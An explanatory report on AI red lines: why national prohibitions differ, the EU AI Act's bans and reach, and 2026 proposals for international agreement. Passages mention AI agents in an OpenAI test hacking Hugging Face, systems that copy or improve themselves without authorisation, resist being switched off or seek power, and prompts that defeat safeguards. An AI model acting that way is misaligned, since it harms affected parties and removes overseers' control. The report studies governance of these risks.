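# AI red lines across countries: why prohibitions differ, how they could be made consistent, and how campaigns have won them

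## What AI red lines are and why they differ between countries

An AI red line is a limit that an AI use, behaviour or capability must not cross, whatever the expected benefit. Governments have written such limits into city ordinances, national laws, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and United Nations texts, and AI companies have written others into their own policies. The phrase became widely used in September 2025 with the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil-society appeal that more than 300 public figures have signed. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions for AI uses and behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

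Most rules on AI instead manage risk, permitting a use as long as the developer or user meets conditions such as testing, documentation or human review. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) illustrates the difference with American product law. Manufacturers may sell cars that have passed extensive safety tests, but the consumer safety regulator banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths. Arms control is an older precedent. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines all rest on the claim that some risks call for prohibition "rather than managed mitigation", as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) puts it.

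Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a statement from a human rights group, puts the boundary between risk management and prohibition at the point where better design no longer helps. More representative data may fix a hiring tool that misjudges some applicants, but no safeguard can fix a system whose purpose is itself harmful. The group presents this as ordinary human rights law, which already restricts practices that are not necessary and proportionate. The fit is slightly awkward, because a proportionality test weighs benefit against harm case by case, while a red line rules out a practice in advance.

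The EU AI Act combines the two approaches. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it sorts AI systems into four risk categories, bans practices in the highest and scales the duties on the rest to their risk. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that using a "high-risk" system is normally lawful if certain requirements are met, but becomes a prohibited practice once it meets all the criteria for a ban.

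Few real prohibitions are as absolute as the definition of a red line. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It covers laws, guidance and draft bills on general-purpose AI (models that can do many tasks) in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions. None of the twenty hosts a developer of frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), so the study excludes the United States and China. It also excludes defence and national security rules. Of the 127 prohibitions it found, 39 were absolute. The rest are conditional, temporary or partial, though politicians and campaigners call many of these red lines too.

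### Use prohibitions and capability thresholds

A use prohibition limits what people do with AI. The standard example is a ban on social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens by how well they comply with official norms. The EU AI Act includes such a ban, but software that could calculate these scores remains legal because the Act prohibits practices rather than technologies, as the Future of Privacy Forum stresses.

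A capability threshold depends on what an AI system can do, regardless of who operates it. One example in the Global Call for AI Red Lines is a ban on developing or deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. A company would breach that line by building such a system, even if nobody used it to cause harm. Campaigners often speak of "behaviours" here because their concern is what the system itself does.

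The two approaches make different parties responsible for preventing surveillance. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a use prohibition that bars a city from running mass surveillance with software capable of it. A behavioural line, in the same article, requires the developer to build an AI agent that will not track the neighbours even when its owner asks. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) notes that authorities typically punish a forbidden use after it happens, but can demand proof about a system's behaviour before anyone deploys it.

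Governments have so far mostly prohibited uses of AI. Schwab and colleagues counted 90 prohibitions on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on harmful outcomes. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. None of the 127 prohibitions defines a capability level at which it takes effect, although the international debate is largely about capabilities.

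The legal form of a red line determines whom it binds. A statute such as the AI Act binds everyone within its scope, while a treaty binds the states that join it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty, but according to Randolph and Rotenberg it only urges countries to consider whether they need moratoriums or bans. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics goes further and calls for prohibiting social scoring and mass surveillance. All 193 member states adopted it, but it is not legally binding.

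A moratorium is a temporary halt, pending evidence or legislation. Five members of the US Congress reintroduced a moratorium bill in September 2026. It would bar federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and make federal grants to states depend on the states adopting matching bans, according to Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*. Courts also draw red lines, but one case at a time. Investigate Europe's *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad* describes a ruling that a school's biometric system was "manifestly disproportionate" because entry badges would have been enough.

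Company policies are the remaining form of red line. Under OpenAI's safety framework, staff must "halt further development" of models with a critical level of cyber-attack capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Early in 2026 its competitor Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites both as precedents. A company's policy binds only that company, which can rewrite it.

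### Five sources of inconsistency

Some states have adopted no red lines. Schwab and colleagues found no prohibition on general-purpose AI in Nigeria, and no rules in South Africa on any of the four subjects they studied. Other governments have considered a use that some jurisdictions ban and decided to permit it. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the UK Home Office promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog to manage the risks of police facial recognition.

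Differing definitions also cause problems. Schwab and colleagues compared the wording of provisions against loss of control, the risk that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, in the Emirates, the Australian state of New South Wales, India and the EU. Emirati ethics guidance rules out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive humans. New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and about kill switches. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances. A system that sought approval before every critical action could satisfy the Indian guideline and still lack the kill switch that New South Wales asks about.

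Rules with numerical thresholds also differ between countries. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>, and a model must also meet two further tests, one on whether it is state of the art and one on severity. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations therefore falls under the EU presumption, which its developer may try to rebut, but outside the Korean class. These thresholds trigger safety duties rather than bans, but bans that used them would differ in the same way.

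Self-improvement is even harder to define. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on whether red lines for automated AI research would work, and one argued that the more concrete such a line becomes, the less closely it tracks the danger it is meant to prevent. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a London meeting thought any cut-off looks arbitrary because developers already use AI to train and improve other AI.

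Two states can also enact the same ban with different exceptions, usually for policing or national security. The EU ban on real-time facial recognition by police has such exceptions, and McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that Italy had switched on a real-time system by October 2026.

Enforcement varies even under a single statute. The AI Act gave member states until August 2025 to designate their authorities and single points of contact. Seven months after that deadline, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 states. States have since notified around 2,000 supervisory authorities, according to *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, a note by the law firm CMS that warns of fragmentation. Elsewhere, the rules themselves often leave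 detection unspecified. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues examined, 56 percent give no indication of who would notice a breach, and 27 of the 39 absolute bans name no means of detection. Their explanation is that absolute bans tend to sit in criminal codes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, while conditional bans usually belong to regimes that already have supervisors.

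The last is displacement, in which a banned product or practice moves to places without the ban. The Pulitzer Center reports that since 2023, more than 1,700 public schools in the Brazilian state of Paraná have taken attendance with face recognition from the Slovak company Innovatrics, scanning up to a million children a day. European authorities had blocked similar uses in schools because they held that children cannot freely consent to them. But according to Investigate Europe's *Exporting Surveillance*, neither EU data protection law nor the AI Act governs what European companies sell outside the EU. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, points out that companies may even export systems that the AI Act prohibits them from selling within the EU. The reporting has prompted a civil action in Brazil, which was still under way when Tech Policy Press published *Brazil's Data Protection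 Agency Faces Landmark Test on Kids and Facial Recognition*.

### One camera system in three states

Suppose a manufacturer offers a system of forty cameras for a railway station that 100,000 people pass through each day. Software converts each passing face into numbers, compares it with a police watchlist of 5,000 people and alerts an officer within seconds of a match. This is live facial recognition, a form of remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, without their participation, by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database. Three imaginary countries, Alder, Birch and Cedar, all announce that they have banned police from using it.

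Alder's law forbids the police to buy such a system but leaves comparing faces lawful. The police cancel their order, and the railway company, which the law does not cover, buys the same forty cameras. It loads the police watchlist and sends every alert to the officers on duty. The software still scans 100,000 faces a day. The law has some value, because purchases leave invoices and tender notices that a journalist can find, and a police force with no willing partner has to go without the system.

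Birch forbids the use itself, whoever owns the cameras, except to find suspects in serious crimes. The police remove shoplifters and fare dodgers from the watchlist, which shrinks from 5,000 names to 300. The software still has to scan all 100,000 passers-by to find anyone on the list, so just as many people are under surveillance. The length of the list depends on how Birch defines "serious". If it means offences that carry ten years in prison, the list may hold 300 names; at three years it might hold 2,000. To reduce the scanning, Birch would need a different kind of condition, such as a judge's warrant limited to certain hours.

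Cedar bans all police use, which makes its law the strictest of the three, but it has no regulator. In the EU, supervisory authorities can obtain a provider's documents, data sets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. Nobody in Cedar has those powers. Cedar's commuters are the best protected of the three as long as the police obey the ban. If the police secretly switched the cameras on, a commuter would have to find out on their own and then go to court. Until someone does, no outsider can tell whether the police are obeying the ban.

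The manufacturer can sell to the railway in Alder and to the police in Birch. If its factory is in Cedar, it can export to both, because Cedar's ban does not cover foreign sales.

### Why governments draw different lines

AI prohibitions differ between countries partly because legal traditions differ. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions are most concentrated where existing law can be extended to cover them. A country whose criminal code already punishes sexual images of children can amend it to cover AI-generated ones, but no criminal code has existing provisions on machines that resist shutdown. The type of law used also affects how strict the prohibitions are. Peru used criminal law, and its prohibitions are absolute, while the EU used product safety regulation, and 90 percent of its prohibitions are conditional. A rule's wording can be a misleading guide to its force. A Japanese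 expert told the researchers that companies read ministry guidance as an order, even though it is not formally binding.

Security interests lead some governments to seek wider exceptions. During the AI Act negotiations, France pressed for a national security exemption with support from eight other governments, including Italy, Hungary and Sweden, according to Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*. France and others also lobbied to let police and border authorities use emotion recognition.

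Industrial competition is a less visible influence. The Future Society reports that participants in the London meeting expected companies to lobby against strict limits and threaten to withdraw their services, and expected governments to argue that they had to win an AI race against rivals. The pattern of legislation is at least consistent with this. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding AI bills among the twenty jurisdictions, while several with larger AI industries prefer voluntary rules. Schwab and colleagues leave open whether industry explains the difference. Their caution seems right, because none of the four bills has passed and an ambitious bill is easy to draft.

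Countries also differ in regulatory capacity. The same researchers recorded 144 public bodies, of which nine are dedicated AI regulators. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. A government without inspectors can still pass a ban, but it may well end up like Cedar.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that these jurisdictions differ because of their institutional starting points rather than disagreement about what matters. That is plausible for the civilian rules they studied. It fits policing and national security less well, where France and its allies wanted a different rule than campaigners did. The distinction matters because a government can create a missing regulator or tighten a loose definition on its own, whereas resolving a conflict of interests requires bargaining or pressure.

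People hold four competing views on how to set limits that hold across borders. Some want a binding global agreement with one set of prohibitions, common definitions and inspections for every state that joins. Others rely on national and regional laws with extraterritorial reach, which apply to companies or conduct outside the country or region that passed them. A third group would start locally, with city bans and temporary halts, hoping that other places copy them. A fourth would let each state set its own limits, because values, threats and institutions differ.

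The choice among them depends on four questions. Can a prohibition work when major powers refuse it? Do exceptions and weak enforcement undo a shared rule? Can countries measure the same line, and can someone other than the regulated party verify that nobody has crossed it? Which campaign tactics have secured prohibitions?

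## The case for one binding international agreement

A national ban on social scoring protects the people who live under it, whatever other countries do, but supporters of a global agreement are concerned with dangers that cross borders. If a company releases an AI model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon, the epidemic that follows will also reach countries that had banned such models. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article by campaigners on the OECD site, says a patchwork of national rules would fail against harms such as pandemics and financial crises.

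*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), issued on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Aguirre heads, recalls a smaller example from the summer of 2026. AI agents in a test run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. Hugging Face had no say over how OpenAI ran the test. Strict rules on AI testing in the victim's own country would not have protected it, because they would not have covered a test held elsewhere.

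Supporters also argue that separate national rules invite countries to compete by weakening them. In an open letter of September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, urged China and the United States to align their approaches so that competition does not encourage "a race to the bottom" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’: Türk*, 2026).

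Suppose two countries can each build AI that improves itself without human direction, and score the outcome for each government from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both build, each gets 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government scores higher by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. An unenforced promise to hold back doesn't change this, because each government still gains by breaking it. A treaty helps if inspectors can detect violations and the penalty lowers the violator's score from 4 to below 3.

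The payoffs change if leaders believe that such a system would escape everyone's control, including its builder's. Building alone might then be worth 2 instead of 4, and each government would hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. The Global Call for AI Red Lines is based on this second case, in which rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would affect them all. Inspections are useful in both cases, because they deter cheating in the first and reassure each government that its rival is holding back in the second.

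These arguments apply only weakly to social scoring, because a country that gives it up does not fall behind its competitors. The case for a global treaty is strongest for capability thresholds, which governments have written into law far less often than limits on how AI is used.

The remaining argument is that states can agree on prohibitions even though they want AI for different things, because a prohibition only requires them to agree on an outcome they all want to avoid. The Global Call's organisers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" among states. Their best evidence is that the American and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 that humans, rather than AI, should control nuclear weapons.

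They also report that six workshops in five countries independently identified the same six areas of concern: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Global Partners Digital also sees broad agreement on where the lines belong, but it lists biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Only manipulation clearly appears on both lists, so the workshops are weaker evidence of general agreement than they seem. Security specialists and human rights lawyers each seem to agree mainly with their own colleagues, and a treaty would need both groups.

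The campaign's list of precedents is also uneven. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a verification body that has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. The list also includes the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning, which is not legally binding.

### The Global Call's lines, institutions and deadline

Three organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the governance non-profit The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced it that morning at the UN. The call's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations as signatories. More than 90 organisations have now signed.

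The signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and former presidents of Ireland and Colombia. A sizeable group is Chinese, including senior academics from Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the AI company Z.ai. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security also signed. Their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, did not, although both had backed an earlier statement that called AI risk a global priority. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* notes that the Global Call, unlike that statement, calls for binding rules. Most of the politicians on the list are legislators or have left office, so few could open a negotiation.

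The organisers offer ten examples of possible red lines. Six limit what people do with AI:

- handing nuclear launch decisions to AI
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- passing off an AI system as a human
- generating child sexual abuse material or manipulating minors
- manipulating large populations with systems that persuade better than human experts

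The other four limit the systems themselves. They cover the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, systems that help build weapons of mass destruction, systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without authorisation, and systems that people cannot immediately switch off if they lose control of them.

Some of these are much closer to usable rules than others. A court could decide whether a chatbot had posed as a human. The hacking example includes finding and exploiting unknown software flaws at a rate that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". To apply that, a regulator would need to know how fast the world's software companies repair their products, which changes from month to month.

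The campaign does not endorse any of the ten. Its organisers leave the choice and wording of red lines to talks between scientists and diplomats. This is probably why so many people have signed, since someone who cares only about autonomous weapons and someone who cares only about engineered pandemics can both do so. By signing, more than 300 people have agreed that red lines should exist, but not on what any of them should be.

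The organisers want a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, a verification process that auditors can check, and an independent body to oversee it. National regulators would license advanced systems, order safety audits and punish violations. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would develop common audit methods and check systems from any company or country. The organisers suggest that the existing network of government AI safety institutes could do some of this work.

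The deadline is the end of 2026, but the organisers' timetable does not include a finished treaty by then. They hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at India's AI summit in February and record a fuller set at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. By December, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them, though neither step would itself prohibit anything.

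By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on a list of AI red lines or begun negotiating a treaty on them. After the Indian summit, Global Partners Digital warned that AI governance was "drifting into a void". The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, weeks after the UN's scientific panel on AI had warned of possible "catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. In late September the campaign's organisers were still asking for negotiations to begin.

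### What leaders have proposed since September 2026

Governments and UN officials became much more active in the autumn, but they mostly proposed oversight. Türk came closest to the campaign's language. He told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that, "at a minimum", the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains should unite around agreed red lines, with independent verification. The speech, Türk (2026), in *HRC63*, also backs an urgent ban on weapons that kill without human involvement, but it does not specify any other line. Few countries host frontier developers or make the chips they depend on, so an agreement among them would require a far smaller negotiation than a treaty among all UN members, though it would depend entirely on the states with the most to lose.

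A week later Türk wrote to governments and companies. Global Issues reports that he asked host countries to make companies report serious incidents, to verify what AI systems can do and to require human rights due diligence. These are oversight measures, and a company could comply with all of them while its systems became steadily more capable.

The largest initiative by serving leaders followed on 21 September. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, organised an appeal that 22 leaders had joined at its launch, according to President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). In President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough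 access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region obtain scientific expertise. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a system crosses a capability threshold.

Only the last request mentions thresholds, and crossing one would trigger a meeting without requiring anyone to stop training or withdraw a model. A standing body that could summon governments at short notice would still be new and might lead to firmer action in a crisis, but the leaders have only asked states to explore the idea.

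The launch signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Japan were not among them. Aguirre notes that, the day after the launch, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The appeal stayed open to new signatures. On 22 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, put the total at 21 countries and the Commission. Two days later, civil society groups counted more than 27 heads of state and government.

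Those groups wanted something stricter. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) calls for governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The signatories object that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits, and propose that governments turn those limits into one common threshold with independent checks. They also want an authority that can enforce rules on systems developers use only internally, auditors who choose what to test and can publish their findings, and ways to shut systems down in a crisis.

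This capability threshold would actually stop something. Because it would lapse once self-improvement became safe, it is closer to a moratorium than to a permanent red line. By 28 September, four days after publication, 22 organisations had signed it, against more than 90 for the Global Call. The text is too new for a fair comparison, but a campaign would probably attract fewer signatures once it names what it wants to stop.

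The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has asked for prohibitions in warfare and for risk management elsewhere. On 24 November he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards those risks demand. He said they should then work towards a multilateral framework for risk management with independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he repeated in the same speech his call for a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and insisted that only humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons. In an earlier speech, published by the United Nations, he argued for common rules by warning that a patchwork of incompatible ones makes compliance more expensive and "protects no one".

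Two weeks before the Security Council debate, some of the countries missing from the September appeal signed a different text in Paris. The version of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on Government.nl lists nine states, including the United Kingdom, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It does not list Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format and sharing information on serious incidents.

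The declaration was still changing on the day it was signed. An earlier copy, Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six states and calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The later Dutch copy adds verification. Supporters of a treaty would welcome that addition, but the declaration provides no inspector to carry it out.

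One clause in Paris comes close to a red line. Developers promise to install mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Requiring an off switch amounts to banning developers from running a model without one, which is similar to the Global Call's example about systems that nobody can switch off. But the promise covers only operations within the developer's control, so it would not apply to a copy that had escaped to someone else's computers, where an off switch would matter most.

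Britain has since proposed a wider agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These subjects are mostly oversight, although the principle that humans must always keep control sounds like a red line. One clear advantage over the September appeal is that both the United States and China belong to the G20.

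The Compact also shows a drawback of waiting for international agreement. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). If the G20 talks drag on, Britain could end up with neither a compact nor an AI law.

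| Proposal (2026) | Prohibition | Capability threshold | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türk, 7 and 14 September | Agreed red lines, mostly unspecified | Limits on self-improvement, according to the civil society statement | Verification, incident reports, due diligence |
| Call for Control, 21 September | None | A trigger for convening states | Testing, independent evaluation, shared incident reports |
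| Civil society statement, 24 September | Limits on self-improvement until it is safe | One common threshold with independent checks | Enforcement authority, auditors, crisis plans |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | None, apart from the implied duty to have an off switch | None | Common evaluation, published results, incident reports |
| Guterres, 24 November | Autonomous weapons and nuclear decisions only | Common baselines, with no level given | Multilateral framework with independent oversight |
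| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Loss of human control, as a principle | None announced | Disclosure and independent checks |

Neither the September appeal nor the Paris Declaration gives a date or condition for turning oversight into a prohibition. For now, signing them commits a government to very little that it would find painful. A treaty supporter could still find hope in this record, because the Paris signatories may be building what a red line will need. States cannot enforce a shared threshold until they have shared tests, and they cannot respond to a breach until someone reports it. How to measure a threshold is also a hard question.

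### What 193 states agreed in 2021

The 2021 recommendation on AI by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, already has nearly universal support. It states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The 193 states that adopted it included China but not the United States, which had left UNESCO in 2018 and did not return until 2023.

Practice still varies as much as before. The recommendation is not binding, so governments that wanted an enforceable ban had to pass one themselves, as the EU did for social scoring, while others could leave their laws unchanged.

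The Recommendation's wording is also open to interpretation. In the imaginary country of Birch, police scan 100,000 railway passengers a day to find 300 suspects. The interior minister can describe this as a targeted search for 300 people, while a passenger can describe it as surveillance of 100,000. Both descriptions are accurate, and the Recommendation does not settle whether the scanning counts as mass surveillance. The Italian and British governments can likewise maintain that looking for people on a watchlist is not mass surveillance. UNESCO has no inspectors to examine the cameras and no court to rule on the claim.

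Campaigners conclude that the next agreement must be binding and have a verifier. That follows, but the same episode weakens their claim that states already broadly agree. States may have accepted the sentence on mass surveillance because they could ignore it without consequence. Their votes in 2021 are poor evidence of how they would vote on a treaty that sent inspectors to their police stations.

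### Whether a universal text must be vague

UNESCO's experience supports the common objection that any global red lines acceptable to almost every state will be too vague to forbid anything in particular. The campaigners' article on the OECD site answers this objection with a method for making lines precise. Drafters first mark out behaviour that is clearly acceptable and behaviour that is clearly not, then work through cases until the grey area between them is negligible. Developers then bear the burden of proof, and a company that cannot show its system will stay within the line has to redesign it.

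This method suits some red lines well. The campaigners expect self-replication to be comparatively easy to define, because an AI system copying itself to another server without permission is an identifiable act. They admit that "power-seeking" is harder, and tentatively define it as any action that leaves the system substantially better able to achieve goals in future. That would cover an AI system that took over a data centre, but it might also cover an office assistant that installed better software to handle a large spreadsheet. The campaigners' fallback is a list of special cases, which could become very long.

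Specialists could do some of the drafting outside a treaty conference. In March 2026, the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban published a report that begins to list ways people might misuse AI in that field. The Global Call's organisers think such lists could be used to draft red lines. Chemical weapons inspectors know which steps in making a nerve agent most amateurs fail at, and a ban on AI help with those steps would be much narrower than a ban on "dangerous" chemistry advice.

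If red lines are an application of human rights law, as Global Partners Digital holds, courts could also fill gaps in a treaty by using their existing rulings on privacy and equality. This would help with surveillance and social scoring, but much less with self-improving AI, on which there are hardly any rulings.

The most demanding part of the campaigners' reply is the burden of proof it places on developers. They concede that developers probably cannot show that today's large language models will not cross a given line, because the models are too opaque and users keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards. Strictly applied, the rule would keep many existing systems off the market until companies found a different way to build them. The campaigners accept this and compare AI developers to the operators of nuclear plants, who must demonstrate an extremely low risk of failure before they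 start a reactor.

The comparison is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the description of red lines as a lowest common denominator. A government can endorse the principle that humans must stay in control of AI while giving up almost nothing. A precise rule might oblige it to halt the products of its most valuable companies, so wording the treaty precisely enough to fix the vagueness would probably also lead some governments not to sign.

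## The case for national and regional laws that reach across borders

The European Union banned social scoring without seeking agreement from any other government. Its law protects about 450 million people, and foreign companies must obey it to do business with them. Supporters of this approach expect a large market's law to create consistency across countries in two ways. Companies may find it cheaper to follow the strictest major law everywhere than to maintain a different product for each country. Legislators elsewhere may copy the law, because adapting an existing text is easier than writing a new one. No foreign state can veto either process, and the EU does not have to make its wording vaguer to win foreign support.

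The EU AI Act is the obvious test of whether a regional law can reach across borders. The Future of Privacy Forum calls it the world's first law to draw AI red lines, and other legislatures have had time to borrow from it.

### What the EU bans and whom the bans reach

The prohibitions are in Article 5 of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts nine of them. In outline, they forbid:

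- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with similar harm
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated part of life
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV
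- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to deduce traits such as race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation
- real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public spaces, with listed exceptions
- generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The first eight have applied since 2 February 2025, and national authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. The ban on sexual images was added by a later amendment and took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

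Some of the bans are narrower than their names suggest. The full wording, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, forbids manipulation only if it distorts someone's behaviour and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. The ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and education, so a shop that reads its customers' moods falls under the Act's high-risk rules.

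Fines for breaking Article 5 are the highest in the EU AI Act. *Chapter XII* sets the maximum at €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more. The 7 percent maximum applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined €7 billion, even if it earned very little of that in Europe.

The threat of fines is weaker for public bodies. Each member state decides whether its own agencies can be fined at all, and fines on EU institutions are capped at €1.5 million. This particularly weakens the ban on social scoring, because government agencies hold much of the data that such scores would need.

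Under *Article 2*, the EU AI Act applies to any provider (roughly, the developer) that places an AI system on the EU market or puts it into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Offering a system online to customers in one member state is enough. The Act also applies to providers and deployers (organisations that use a system professionally) outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU.

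Suppose an employer in Dublin sends recordings of staff meetings to a contractor in Manila, who runs emotion recognition software on them and returns a score for each employee. The Act applies to the contractor because the scores enter the EU, even though the software never does. Without this rule, an employer could avoid the ban by sending the work outside the EU.

The limits of the rule are uncertain. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) points out that Article 2 refers to output that "is used" in the EU, while the introductory recital that explains it refers to output "intended to be used" there. If the contractor in Manila wrote its report for a client in Brazil, who then forwarded it to an office in Lisbon, Article 2 would cover the contractor but the recital's wording would not. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, so the broader reading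 is probably correct. That reading is harder to defend as fair, because the contractor could not have known that it needed to comply.

To enforce a law against foreign companies, the EU also needs something it can take away from them. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that scrapes faces from the internet, €30.5 million under the EU's data protection law, which also covers some companies abroad. Clearview replied that it had no offices or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. A company that sells advertising or cloud services to Europeans would risk losing that business if it responded the same way.

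### How the Commission tries to align 27 countries

Foreign companies can follow a single EU rule only if regulators in all 27 member states apply it the same way. That is difficult because there are so many regulators, even within one country. Under an Irish bill of February 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the central bank would enforce the prohibitions in financial services, the workplace relations body would enforce them in employment, and the media regulator and the data protection authority would each enforce some of the rest.

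The European Commission's main tool for aligning these authorities is its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines break each ban into its conditions and give examples of practices that are and aren't prohibited. The Commission published a draft in February 2025, two days after the bans took effect, and formally adopted the guidelines that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

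The guidelines settle several questions that regulators might otherwise answer differently. An employer who uses software to read employees' emotions breaks the ban even if the vendor's contract forbids that use. Vendors of general-purpose chatbots should also build in safeguards against prohibited uses that they can reasonably foresee, as far as this is feasible and proportionate. The bans also apply to systems released as free, open-source software.

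However, the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, and the Commission describes its examples as "merely indicative" because each case needs a separate assessment. Regulators in Madrid and Warsaw could read the same guidelines and reach different decisions without breaking any rule.

The text even gives regulators grounds to disagree. Under it, authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the largest fines. Yet the ban on social scoring is described as covering every sector, public and private. These statements are compatible, since a ban can apply to many organisations and still require strict proof, but regulators will rely on whichever passage fits how cautious or ambitious they are.

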